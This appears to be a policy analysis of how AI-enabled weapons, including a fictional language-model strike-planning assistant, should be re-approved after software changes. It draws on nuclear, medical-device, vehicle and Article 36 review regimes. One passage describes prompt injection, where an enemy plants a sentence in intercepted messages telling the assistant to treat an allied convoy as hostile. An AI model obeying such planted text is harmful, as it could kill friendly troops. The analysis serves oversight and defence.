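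The services now develop weapons. A command that did this and also ran operations could fix faults faster because the people who notice them would work with the people who can repair them. But the same headquarters might then write an update, judge whether it needed review and use it in combat. The command's founders have not explained publicly how they would separate those jobs.

### How fast Ukraine and Russia adapt

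Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has compressed Ukrainian development cycles from years into "weeks or even days". Other estimates are longer. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the think tank CNA, put the cycle of new drones and new defenses at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, another think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that cycles typically took a few months and occasionally a few weeks.

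A six-week review takes up almost half the useful life of an update that stays useful for 13 weeks, and an update that stays useful for only two weeks would be obsolete four weeks before approval. Even the slower estimates therefore support the administration's complaint about long reviews.

The most detailed record covers Russian hardware. Russia began using Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, which it calls Geran, in 2022 and has altered them constantly since. The dates below come from CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

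| Change | Dates | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|
| More antenna elements, to resist jamming | 8 in a circle by January 2025; 16 by March; a new 16-element layout about three months later | Two to three months |
| A modem that reports the drone's position | Taped to one drone in November 2023; on almost all by June 2025 | 19 months |
| Radios that relay signals from drone to drone | Introduced in summer 2025; in all series by early 2026 | Well under a year |

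CSIS describes this pace as "weeks rather than years". The dates it gives suggest a pace of months for most of the changes that lasted, though engineers may have made many smaller changes in between.

There is less evidence about software. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes how Ukrainians adapted free radio and flight-control programs so that their drones can diagnose jamming and switch channels automatically. Engineers can probably release such changes much faster than a new antenna, but the account gives no dates.

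Most of these changes help a drone reach its target or stay in contact with its operator, and few let software choose what to attack. The Geran's new radios and cameras even gave people more control. Early versions flew to preset coordinates, but an operator watching live video can redirect later ones in flight.

Ukraine's explosive sea drones are another example. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu credits Ukraine with fielding "imperfect but usable systems quickly" and learning in combat instead of in program reviews. The first publicly reported attack came on October 29, 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. By 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged about 30 percent of the naval forces centered on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. People steered the boats by satellite link, an approach Kasapoğlu believes was faster than developing and certifying a fully autonomous system.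 The US senior review would not have delayed weapons like these, because a boat that a person steers to its target is not autonomous.

Much of the most urgent American work is also exempt from senior review. Hegseth's recent guidance on counter-drone weapons aims to shorten the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base against equipment, so their delays must come largely from other steps, such as testing and contracting.

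Rapid change can also spread a mistake. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. A technical report that appears to be Russian attributed the increase to a flaw in an antenna design, although CSIS could not confirm that Gerans carried that antenna. Russia can replace a batch of cheap drones, but a fault in software that chooses targets could kill the user's own troops.

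### Friendly fire and enemy manipulation

In its June letter, Senator Gallego's office (2026) asked about friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. The question therefore covers Versions B, C and D of the assistant.

Gallego also warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory. If an enemy tricked a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians, the host government might close a base. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their countries.

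The Department of Defense's 2023 directive already requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. But a new tool can expose an agent to attacks that testers had no reason to consider. A language model receives both instructions and data as text. If someone connects the strike-planning assistant to intercepted enemy messages, the enemy could plant a sentence in one of them telling the assistant to treat an allied convoy as hostile.

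Supporters can reply that manipulation is also a reason for speed, because once an enemy has found a weakness, every day of review gives the enemy another day to exploit it. This is a good argument for quick repairs, but it is much less persuasive for an update that adds a tool or removes an approval step, because such a change can create a new weakness.

### An annual review and an afternoon's edit

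The annual review of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered could keep the directive's definitions current, but officials would be reviewing the policy rather than each weapon. If a unit connects a new tool just after a review, officials may not look at the policy again for a year, and even then they would not have to examine that unit's software.

Supporters answer that the annual review was never supposed to catch such edits. They rely on commanders, continuous testing and the ability to correct a system that misbehaves. Nguyen describes the intended standard as a system tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and a dedicated test range, which could make checks faster.

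This answer works if every edit is tested and reported to the commander. But someone in the field may change a prompt without testing it or telling the commander, who would still be responsible for the result but could not have stopped the change.

Monitoring also takes time to reveal a fault, and restoring the old prompt does not undo strikes already made. The pace of the Iran war was about 340 targets a day. At that pace, if an edit made one target in a hundred wrong and the staff took a day to notice, they would already have struck three or four wrong targets.

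## The view that one approval should cover a defined range of changes

Senior officials could approve a weapon along with a range of later changes and the tests that each change must pass. The developer could then release an update within that range in days, and would need a new approval only for a change outside it. Supporters agree that reviews are slow, but they want officials to set the limits before anyone changes the weapon.

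Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and cars already let companies make some changes on terms like these.

### Advisers inside defense firms

Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that review should start while engineers are still developing the weapon. They want the United States and other NATO militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to give advice if the company wants it. Review would become "a continuous process running alongside development" instead of a hurdle at the end.

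Proponents mainly argue that machine learning changes faster than anyone can test it. A military has good reason to retrain a fielded model on new data from the war it is fighting, but testing the model may take longer than building the next version. If reviewers look only at finished weapons, they fall behind the technology. If they find a flaw late, engineers may also have to redo every later version built on the flawed one.

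Wood and Hamilton do not think that removing bureaucratic rules would solve this, partly because small changes to training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. They also warn that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some deadly. The advisers would help with the legal weapons review, the senior review and testing, which all draw on the same evidence.

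Other writers describe the same mismatch. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists adaptation after deployment among the risks that existing oversight was not designed to address. In Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a British barrister argues that software updates turn a single legal review into a series of repeated reviews, and that lawyers have not settled how much a weapon must change before it counts as new.

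Early advice could shorten each review but would not reduce the number of reviews. If every model update still needs three senior signatures, updates will be delayed however well the lawyers know the product. The advisers would also be a weak check on the firm, because the firm would decide when they speak and, as Wood and Hamilton intend, they would add no oversight. Someone still has to decide which changes may go ahead without a new approval.

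The Pentagon has started to do this for testing, but not for the senior review. Its acquisition reforms direct the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to write policies that allow continuous updates to fielded systems and modifications "within established parameters", according to GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. Developers could also replace components without requalifying the whole system. The difficult part is choosing the parameters.

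### Nuclear plants: eight criteria

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of an American nuclear plant may make many changes to its equipment and procedures without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC rewrote the rule in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). The current text appears in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyzes possible accidents. The owner first decides whether a proposal counts as a change, meaning that it adds, modifies or removes something in a way that affects a design function, the way people control that function or the analysis showing that it works. If the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's license, the owner needs the NRC's approval. The owner also needs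 approval if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the report analyzes more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
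6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from the report's method of analyzing safety.

If none of these applies, the owner can go ahead. The owner makes that judgment and must record the reasons in a written evaluation. At least every 24 months, the owner sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. The owner must keep records of changes to the facility for as long as the license lasts. NRC inspectors can check the owner's reasoning against the agency's guidance, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001).

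The San Onofre plant in Southern California shows the risk of relying on those checks. Its owner, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011 under this rule, without a license amendment. In January 2012 the plant shut down after a minor radiation leak, and hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators turned out to be damaged, according to Associated Press' *Inspector faults regulator on nuke plant review*. The NRC later blamed vibration caused by design modifications, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

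The agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General, concluded in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) that NRC inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009, before the new generators went in, to notice shortcomings in how Edison had used the rule. A former NRC deputy administrator told the investigators that a license amendment review might have uncovered the basic design flaw, Utility Dive reported. The NRC had ordered a review of its own response in March 2014, before the watchdog reported, and NRC staff later added the watchdog's findings to that review. The finished review discussed 17 actions, including better assurance that plants comply with 50.59, although NRC (2015) described the existing oversight tools as already effective.

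San Onofre shows that an inspector can read an owner's paperwork and miss a serious problem, even with plenty of time before the equipment starts running. Because it is only one plant, we can't use it to estimate how often owners misjudge changes.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the rule. The proposal would let owners use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Owners with an acceptable program for checking their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized a different rule, its first major one under the president's order to speed up licensing, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026).

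### Medical devices: a plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a narrower approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer has to name its changes beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviews together with the device, whereas a nuclear plant's owner can apply the eight criteria to almost any change, including one that nobody foresaw.

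The plan has three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail and an August 2025 reissue keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The manufacturer states how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance.
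- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and other measures will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer decides whether each update fits it. If the plan lists the change and the new version passes the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can release it and document the decision in its quality records. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new submission. A listed change that fails its tests will probably need one too if the manufacturer still wants to release it.

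The FDA recommends limiting the range to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. Examples include retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patients, or making it work with another brand of scanner. The agency will also consider automatic updates and versions that adapt to a particular hospital, and it suggests firm limits on what an automatic update may change.

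A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally puts an illegal product on the market, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. But the agency does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, even when it reviews a later version of the device. It asks only for a summary, to understand how the device now performs. The company's own tests and records are therefore the main safeguard after authorization.

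There is little evidence on how well manufacturers use the plans, because Congress wrote them into law only in December 2022. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized plans through all three of its main routes to market. Those authorizations are evidence that companies can write acceptable plans, but applying the plans honestly for years is harder.

### Cars: an identifier for approved software

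In many countries, a carmaker cannot sell a model of vehicle until a government confirms that it meets safety and environmental rules. This confirmation is called type approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends the system to software, which can change after the car leaves the factory.

The manufacturer must first set up a system for managing updates and obtain a certificate for it. The manufacturer then assigns an identifier to software that matters to type approval. For steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers, the identifier starts with "RX79" and continues with a number for the software version, according to the testing company UL. The manufacturer must also be able to restore the earlier software if an update fails or stops partway.

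For every update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects the existing type approval or requires extending it. The manufacturer must also be able to show at any time which software versions an identifier stands for, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis. The same duties apply to updates delivered over the air and by cable in a workshop. Auditors usually examine the update system together with the manufacturer's cybersecurity.

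The identifier lets an official compare the software in a car with the software its approval was based on. It does not prove that the manufacturer was right to treat an update as irrelevant to safety, and public evidence on how often manufacturers get this wrong is hard to find. The regulation is also still developing, and its newest series of amendments may force manufacturers to change their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

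### The same rules applied to a weapon

Suppose senior officials have approved Version D of the fictional strike-planning assistant, which nominates missile launchers and sends their coordinates to munitions unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. The table shows how the Pentagon might handle four later changes if it borrowed each system.

| Change to Version D | Nuclear rule | Device plan | Vehicle regulation |
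|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to recognize the same launchers in snow | Allowed if errors rise no more than minimally | Allowed if the plan lists it and the new model passes | The developer assesses whether the approval still holds |
| A prompt that adds fuel trucks to the targets | Needs approval if it makes a new kind of accident possible, such as hitting a civilian tanker | Outside the plan, because the intended use changes | Probably needs an extension |
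| A countdown of 5 seconds instead of 30 | Probably needs approval | Probably needs a new submission, unless the plan lists it | Depends on whether the countdown is part of the approved software |
| A model update after which the assistant stops sending coordinates | Needs approval if the loss has a result that nobody analyzed | Fails its tests, if they cover this function | Needs an assessment; restoring the old version is required only if the update itself fails |

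The nuclear rule handles the shorter countdown best. A plant's baseline includes "assumed operator actions and response times", so an owner who gives operators less time to act must evaluate that as a change. The directive's modification clause has no such wording.

The device plan comes closest to addressing units that adapt the assistant to their own area. A manufacturer that wants different versions in different hospitals must state which local conditions justify the differences. A developer could likewise let a unit in the Arctic use a different image model but not a different list of targets.

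Even if the three senior officials approved a range of changes, the changes would still need a separate legal review. Pentagon policy requires one for every new or modified weapon, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute. Lawyers would therefore also have to approve the range or review each update.

### Enemies and missing data

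Unlike a steam generator, a weapon faces an enemy who will look for whatever its tests left out. If the tests use launchers under green nets, the enemy can buy white nets, so a pass mark that was meaningful when it was set may mean little a few months later.

This objection is stronger against the device plan than against the nuclear rule. The most urgent updates will often respond to enemy tricks that nobody predicted, so a list of planned changes would omit them. Criteria about effects, such as whether a change makes a new kind of accident possible, can cover a fix that nobody foresaw when officials approved the weapon. The developer could also agree in advance to test every update against a team that plays the enemy and can invent new tricks. But the criteria work only if someone has already analyzed how the weapon can fail, and for a general-purpose model that analysis will have large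 gaps.

Getting suitable test data is a harder problem. The FDA expects test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from several sites. Hospitals produce such data every day, but a military at peace may have few images of an enemy's newest launcher, and most of those will be secret.

To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 nominations are wrong, testers need 299 independent trials without a mistake, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. After 50 trials without a mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 6 percent. Fifty pictures from one flight over one launcher provide far less evidence than 50 independent trials.

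Simulation and exercises can supply more cases, though they test the model on what its own side imagines the enemy will do. Advisers with security clearances could help a company understand secret data that it cannot hold. Secrecy would still limit outside scrutiny. Congress, reporters and an inspector general could examine what went wrong at San Onofre, but the Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike.

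### The developer as judge

In all three systems, the company that wants the change also decides whether it needs permission. Defense firms would have an interest in finding that their updates were minor, as would a program office with a deadline or a commander whose drones had stopped working.

The usual answer is that regulators cannot examine every change themselves, and that written reasons make a dishonest or careless judgment easier to find later. That is persuasive for a pump, but a weapon may carry out hundreds of strikes before an auditor opens the file, especially if reports are due only every 24 months, as they are for nuclear plants. A Pentagon version would need much quicker reporting and independent testers to repeat a sample of the developer's tests. The department's proposed cut to its main operational testing office would be a step away from independent testing.

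Wood and Hamilton's advisers could better inform the developer's judgment, but they should not also audit it. A lawyer who has spent a year helping to design an approval screen will find it awkward to report that the screen is inadequate. And if the company can choose when to ask for advice, it may not ask about the change it most wants to make.

### When small changes add up

The nuclear rule also has a weakness in how it measures a "minimal" increase. After an owner makes a change under 50.59, the safety report counts as including it, even before the owner formally updates the report. The next change is then compared with the altered plant, so a series of minimal increases can produce a plant very different from the one the NRC licensed.

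Suppose a similar rule let a weapon's developer release any update that raised the rate of wrong nominations by no more than a tenth over the previous version. If 1 nomination in 100 was wrong at the start, and the developer released an update each month that used the full allowance, the rate after *n* updates would be 1.1ⁿ percent. It would pass 2 percent after eight months and reach almost 10 percent after two years. If the developer instead had to compare each update with the version officials approved, the rate could never exceed 1.1 percent.

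Real updates would mostly improve the weapon, so this is a worst case. But testers would struggle to detect the drift by comparing each version with the one before it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to 1.1 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 160,000 trials of each version. For a rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, they would need only 100 to 150. Comparing the newest version with the approved one is therefore stricter and requires fewer trials.

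The nuclear rule does contain some fixed limits. An owner cannot use 50.59 to alter the technical specifications or the design limits for the barriers around radioactive material, even in small steps. A weapon's approval could include similar limits, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for the operator to object.

American law on medical devices guards against drift in another way. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before those changes. Manufacturers can use a changed version for this comparison only after the FDA clears it in a new submission. The three-year expiry date in the Coons-Reed bill would do something similar for weapons.

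Changes can also combine in ways that an error rate does not capture. One approved update might give the assistant a tool for sending coordinates, with an operator confirming each use. Another might treat routine confirmations as given if the operator does not respond within 30 seconds, which seems harmless while the assistant can only add entries to a list. If two teams test these updates separately against the approved version, both may pass. With both installed, the weapon no longer waits for its operator, and only a test of the complete configuration would reveal this.

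## The view that unpredictable systems should not be approved at all

Approving a range of later changes makes sense only if tests can show how a weapon will behave after each change. Some lawyers, campaigners and AI developers doubt that tests can show how a weapon that uses a general-purpose model will behave, even if nobody changes it. If they are right, officials who approve such a weapon do not know how it will behave, and requiring them to approve it again after a change does not solve this problem.

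The argument against approval is that a model may do things its testers did not expect, and that its configuration may change so often that old test results no longer apply. Engineers can mostly prevent these changes by freezing the model version, prompt, tools and memory. But a frozen model can still behave unexpectedly when the battlefield differs from the tests, so the argument depends mainly on whether anyone can predict the model's behavior.

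### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires governments that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review can therefore reject the weapon altogether or limit where and how forces may use it.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 countries have joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Both still conduct reviews. The United States set up its process in 1974, before the treaty existed, and regards it as policy rather than a treaty duty. Buchan argues that the United States also has a narrower legal duty, because the Geneva Conventions require governments to "ensure respect" for the law of war. He thinks this duty requires a review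 before a weapon is fielded, but not necessarily during earlier research.

Many countries that have joined the protocol probably break this rule. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries worldwide are known to review new weapons. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers have rejected a weapon.

Reviewers have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan gives several reasons why this is hard with AI. Developers often cannot explain why a model acts as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". A system that keeps learning may change after the tests. An enemy can also disguise a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

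Buchan wants technical experts to convince reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may restrict the system to defense or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those limits are not enough, reviewers may find that forces cannot use the weapon lawfully. Governments can therefore refuse an unpredictable weapon without a new treaty. Supporters of a ban want a fixed rule because a case-by-case judgment is easier to bend in wartime.

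### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of war, addressed this in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006). The guide calls for a review when a modification alters an existing weapon's function. It also calls for one when someone modifies a weapon that has already passed a legal review, and it sets no minimum size for that change. An ICRC factsheet on legal reviews is similarly broad.

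Taken literally, this would require a lawyer to review every prompt edit on a weapon that has already passed review. Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change. In his example, software that defends a military's own network would need another review if a developer let it attack enemy networks. A drone made lighter to save fuel would not need one. Britain's stated practice is stricter and requires a further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

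Under Buchan's test, the strike-planning assistant would probably need a new legal review when Version C becomes Version D and can send coordinates without the operator. A prompt that adds fuel trucks to the target list would probably require one too. It is less clear whether cutting the countdown from 30 seconds to 5 is a material change, since the assistant can do the same things as before.

Lawand and colleagues also recommend a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the military has bought it. This is especially useful for AI because nobody has to prove that anything was modified. If Version D began to misclassify buses as launchers, those errors would be enough to call for a new review, whether a model update or new camouflage caused them.

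Article 36 also reaches further than American practice because it covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan counts software that helps people identify targets as such a means, so Version B would need a legal review in a country that follows his reading. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers would first have to decide whether the assistant is an integral part of one.

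### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments to agree on new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. They would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, with a person supervising and able to step in.

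The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so engineers would not have to predict every output of a model. The word "sufficiently" in the test also leaves room for judgment. But governments would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much, which is as hard as deciding which changes "substantially differ" under Directive 3000.09.

Governments have discussed such rules since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. During the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

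A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week but was weakened over the final night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". A group of government experts will draft "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

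The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it "regrets" the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The talks have so far done little about weapons that change after review. In 2019 the countries adopted guiding principles that repeat the duty to review new weapons but do not explain when a modified weapon counts as new. Løvold describes the planned instrument as having "no clear content", so the experts could take up the question or ignore it.

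### How Britain handles unpredictable AI

Britain has joined the protocol and has a detailed policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The policy covers everything from personnel software to weapons, including planning tools and object-recognition software, so it would apply to all five versions of the strike-planning assistant.

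The ministry accepts in its policy that AI is partly unpredictable. The policy defines a reliable system as one that achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable limits, even if nobody can predict every output. Developers must define the conditions in which the system is meant to work and constrain its behavior, for example by place, time or function. But the ministry recognizes that unpredictable or adaptive behavior can make it too hard to establish whether a system is safe. If that risk is too great, "AI must not be adopted".

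Who approves a system depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, and lethal uses get special attention. Systems with the two highest of five risk ratings go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Those with the middle rating go to a defense-wide committee, and individual defense organizations handle those with the two lowest.

Several rules apply to changes:

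- Teams must repeat the ethical risk assessment after "material changes to scope or outputs" that suggest a different level of risk. The result determines who has to approve the project.
- If the context of use changes, teams must re-examine how people control the system and who is responsible for it.
- After an update, testers must check old behavior as well as new, in case the model has lost an ability or drifted.
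- Teams must monitor performance in use. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

The test of old behavior should show that a model update has turned Version D into Version E, which no longer sends coordinates. The duty to withdraw a misbehaving system is also stronger than anything in Directive 3000.09.

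JSP 936 does not list prompts or tools among the changes that need approval, though it defines software broadly enough to include operating procedures and data. A shorter countdown may not count as a material change to "scope or outputs". But the ministry also requires teams to design systems around their users, including when updating systems already in service, so testers have a reason to ask whether five seconds is enough.

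How well this works in practice is uncertain. The ministry's cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. By 2025 each major defense organization had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These appointments show who is in charge, but not whether anyone has withdrawn or refused to approve a system. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the policy.

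### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic made a narrower version of the argument in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had a $200 million contract from July 2025 and had loosened its terms for national security work. It still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

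On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. In a public statement that day, Amodei argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the company had offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

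Amodei was therefore objecting to current models, not to autonomous weapons in general. He did not say how reliable a model would have to be, so his position is hard to turn into an approval rule. His company's ban would cover Version D but apparently not Version B, because Claude was reportedly ranking targets inside Maven at the time.

A weapon can be lawful in principle and still work badly, so the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" does not resolve the concern about reliability. Under that demand, the government would decide whether the model is good enough. The senior review, the legal review and testing would have to prevent the unreliable uses that the vendor's ban had ruled out.

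Anthropic and Under Secretary Michael both worried about unpredictable behavior. Anthropic feared that a model in charge of a weapon would attack the wrong target, while Michael feared that a model would refuse an order during an operation.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that on August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, calling it retaliation for protected speech and "arbitrary and capricious". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s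 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Although Anthropic won in San Francisco, excluding Claude still has legal support because of the appeals court's ruling. On the reported grounds, neither decision settles whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

### People and older weapons are unpredictable too

Critics of this view say that if predictability were essential, armies would have to give up much of what they already use. Soldiers sometimes panic, misread maps and shoot at their own side, and militaries have used weapons whose exact targets nobody knew in advance. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

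JSP 936 offers a more practical standard. Where AI replaces a human decision, developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. If software picked the wrong target once in every 200 strikes and people did so four times, banning the software would lead to three extra mistakes in every 200 strikes.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the Harpy's unpredictability is limited. Its users may not know which radar it will hit, but they know it looks for radar signals, whereas nobody can give such a short description of what a language model responds to.

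Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a new disguise has a 10 percent chance of fooling any one crew. If 100 crews judge it independently, about ten will be fooled. If 100 weapons run on the same model and the disguise has a 10 percent chance of fooling it, the average is also ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 weapons are fooled. Crews with the same training also share some weaknesses, so the real difference is smaller.

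This reply shows that an average error rate from peacetime tests is not enough to establish that AI is safer than people, though it does not show that AI is worse. The average is especially inadequate when an enemy is looking for a weakness that every copy of the AI shares.

### Limits around an unpredictable part

Engineers often build dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. They could do the same with a language model by surrounding it with ordinary software that enforces firm limits. For example, Version D might be limited to sending two munitions, within half an hour, into a stretch of open sea that the operator has marked. The model could not order a third strike or a strike on land, however strangely it behaved.

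This is a strong objection to a complete ban, and the ICRC itself largely accepts it in proposing limits on area and duration. But the limits make the outcome acceptable only if they also exclude the worst mistakes. Two munitions are enough to destroy a school, and if the permitted area includes a town, the assistant still has to tell a launcher from a bus.

If a unit edits the limits to enlarge the permitted area or allow more munitions, the original safety argument no longer holds. Reapproval rules are therefore still useful for unpredictable systems, provided that the limits are in code outside the model and nobody can loosen them without a new review. If no such limits would prevent an unacceptable strike, the case for refusing approval is much stronger.

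### Rivals may not hold back

Opponents of a ban expect that law-abiding countries would give up useful weapons while their enemies kept them. In February 2025, Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator. Russia also refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in Geneva.

How much militaries would lose from a ban depends on what it covers. The ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons with predictable effects, and many defenses against missiles and drones could meet that standard. Tan knows of no reports that the US military currently deploys offensive fully autonomous weapons, so refusing unpredictable weapons would mostly restrict future projects.

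A rival's decision to field such a weapon also does not make an American copy more reliable, and a copy that attacks friendly troops helps the enemy. But the objection is stronger if an imperfect weapon would save more of its own side's soldiers than it endangered, for example when jamming has cut every link to an operator. Officials would then need to know how often the weapon fails in those conditions, and a software change could make their last estimate wrong.

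## Can reviewers tell in advance which software changes matter?

Some people want to approve a weapon together with a range of later changes, and others would refuse to approve an unpredictable weapon at all. They disagree partly about whether engineers can read a proposed edit and tell how it will alter the weapon's behavior. If engineers can, officials can write a sensible list of permitted changes instead of guessing.

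The case for keeping the current directive and the case for a statute both depend on predicting which software changes will matter. Directive 3000.09 calls for a new senior review when a changed weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one, and the Senate bills use similar words. Someone has to decide whether a change meets that standard before the new version goes into use, often from only a description of the change. Supporters of faster fielding rely less on prediction because they expect testing and monitoring to catch mistakes.

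Most of the evidence comes from civilian agents that write code or play puzzle games. It shows how much a configuration change can alter an agent's behavior, but it can't show how often a similar change would matter in a weapon.

### Memory settings and other agent software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard scaffold and 100 percent with an adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8 to 97.5 percent. The scores measure the agent's efficiency compared with human players, not the share of games it solved.

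The two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted one preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. The table gives the scores of an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each row is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

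| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
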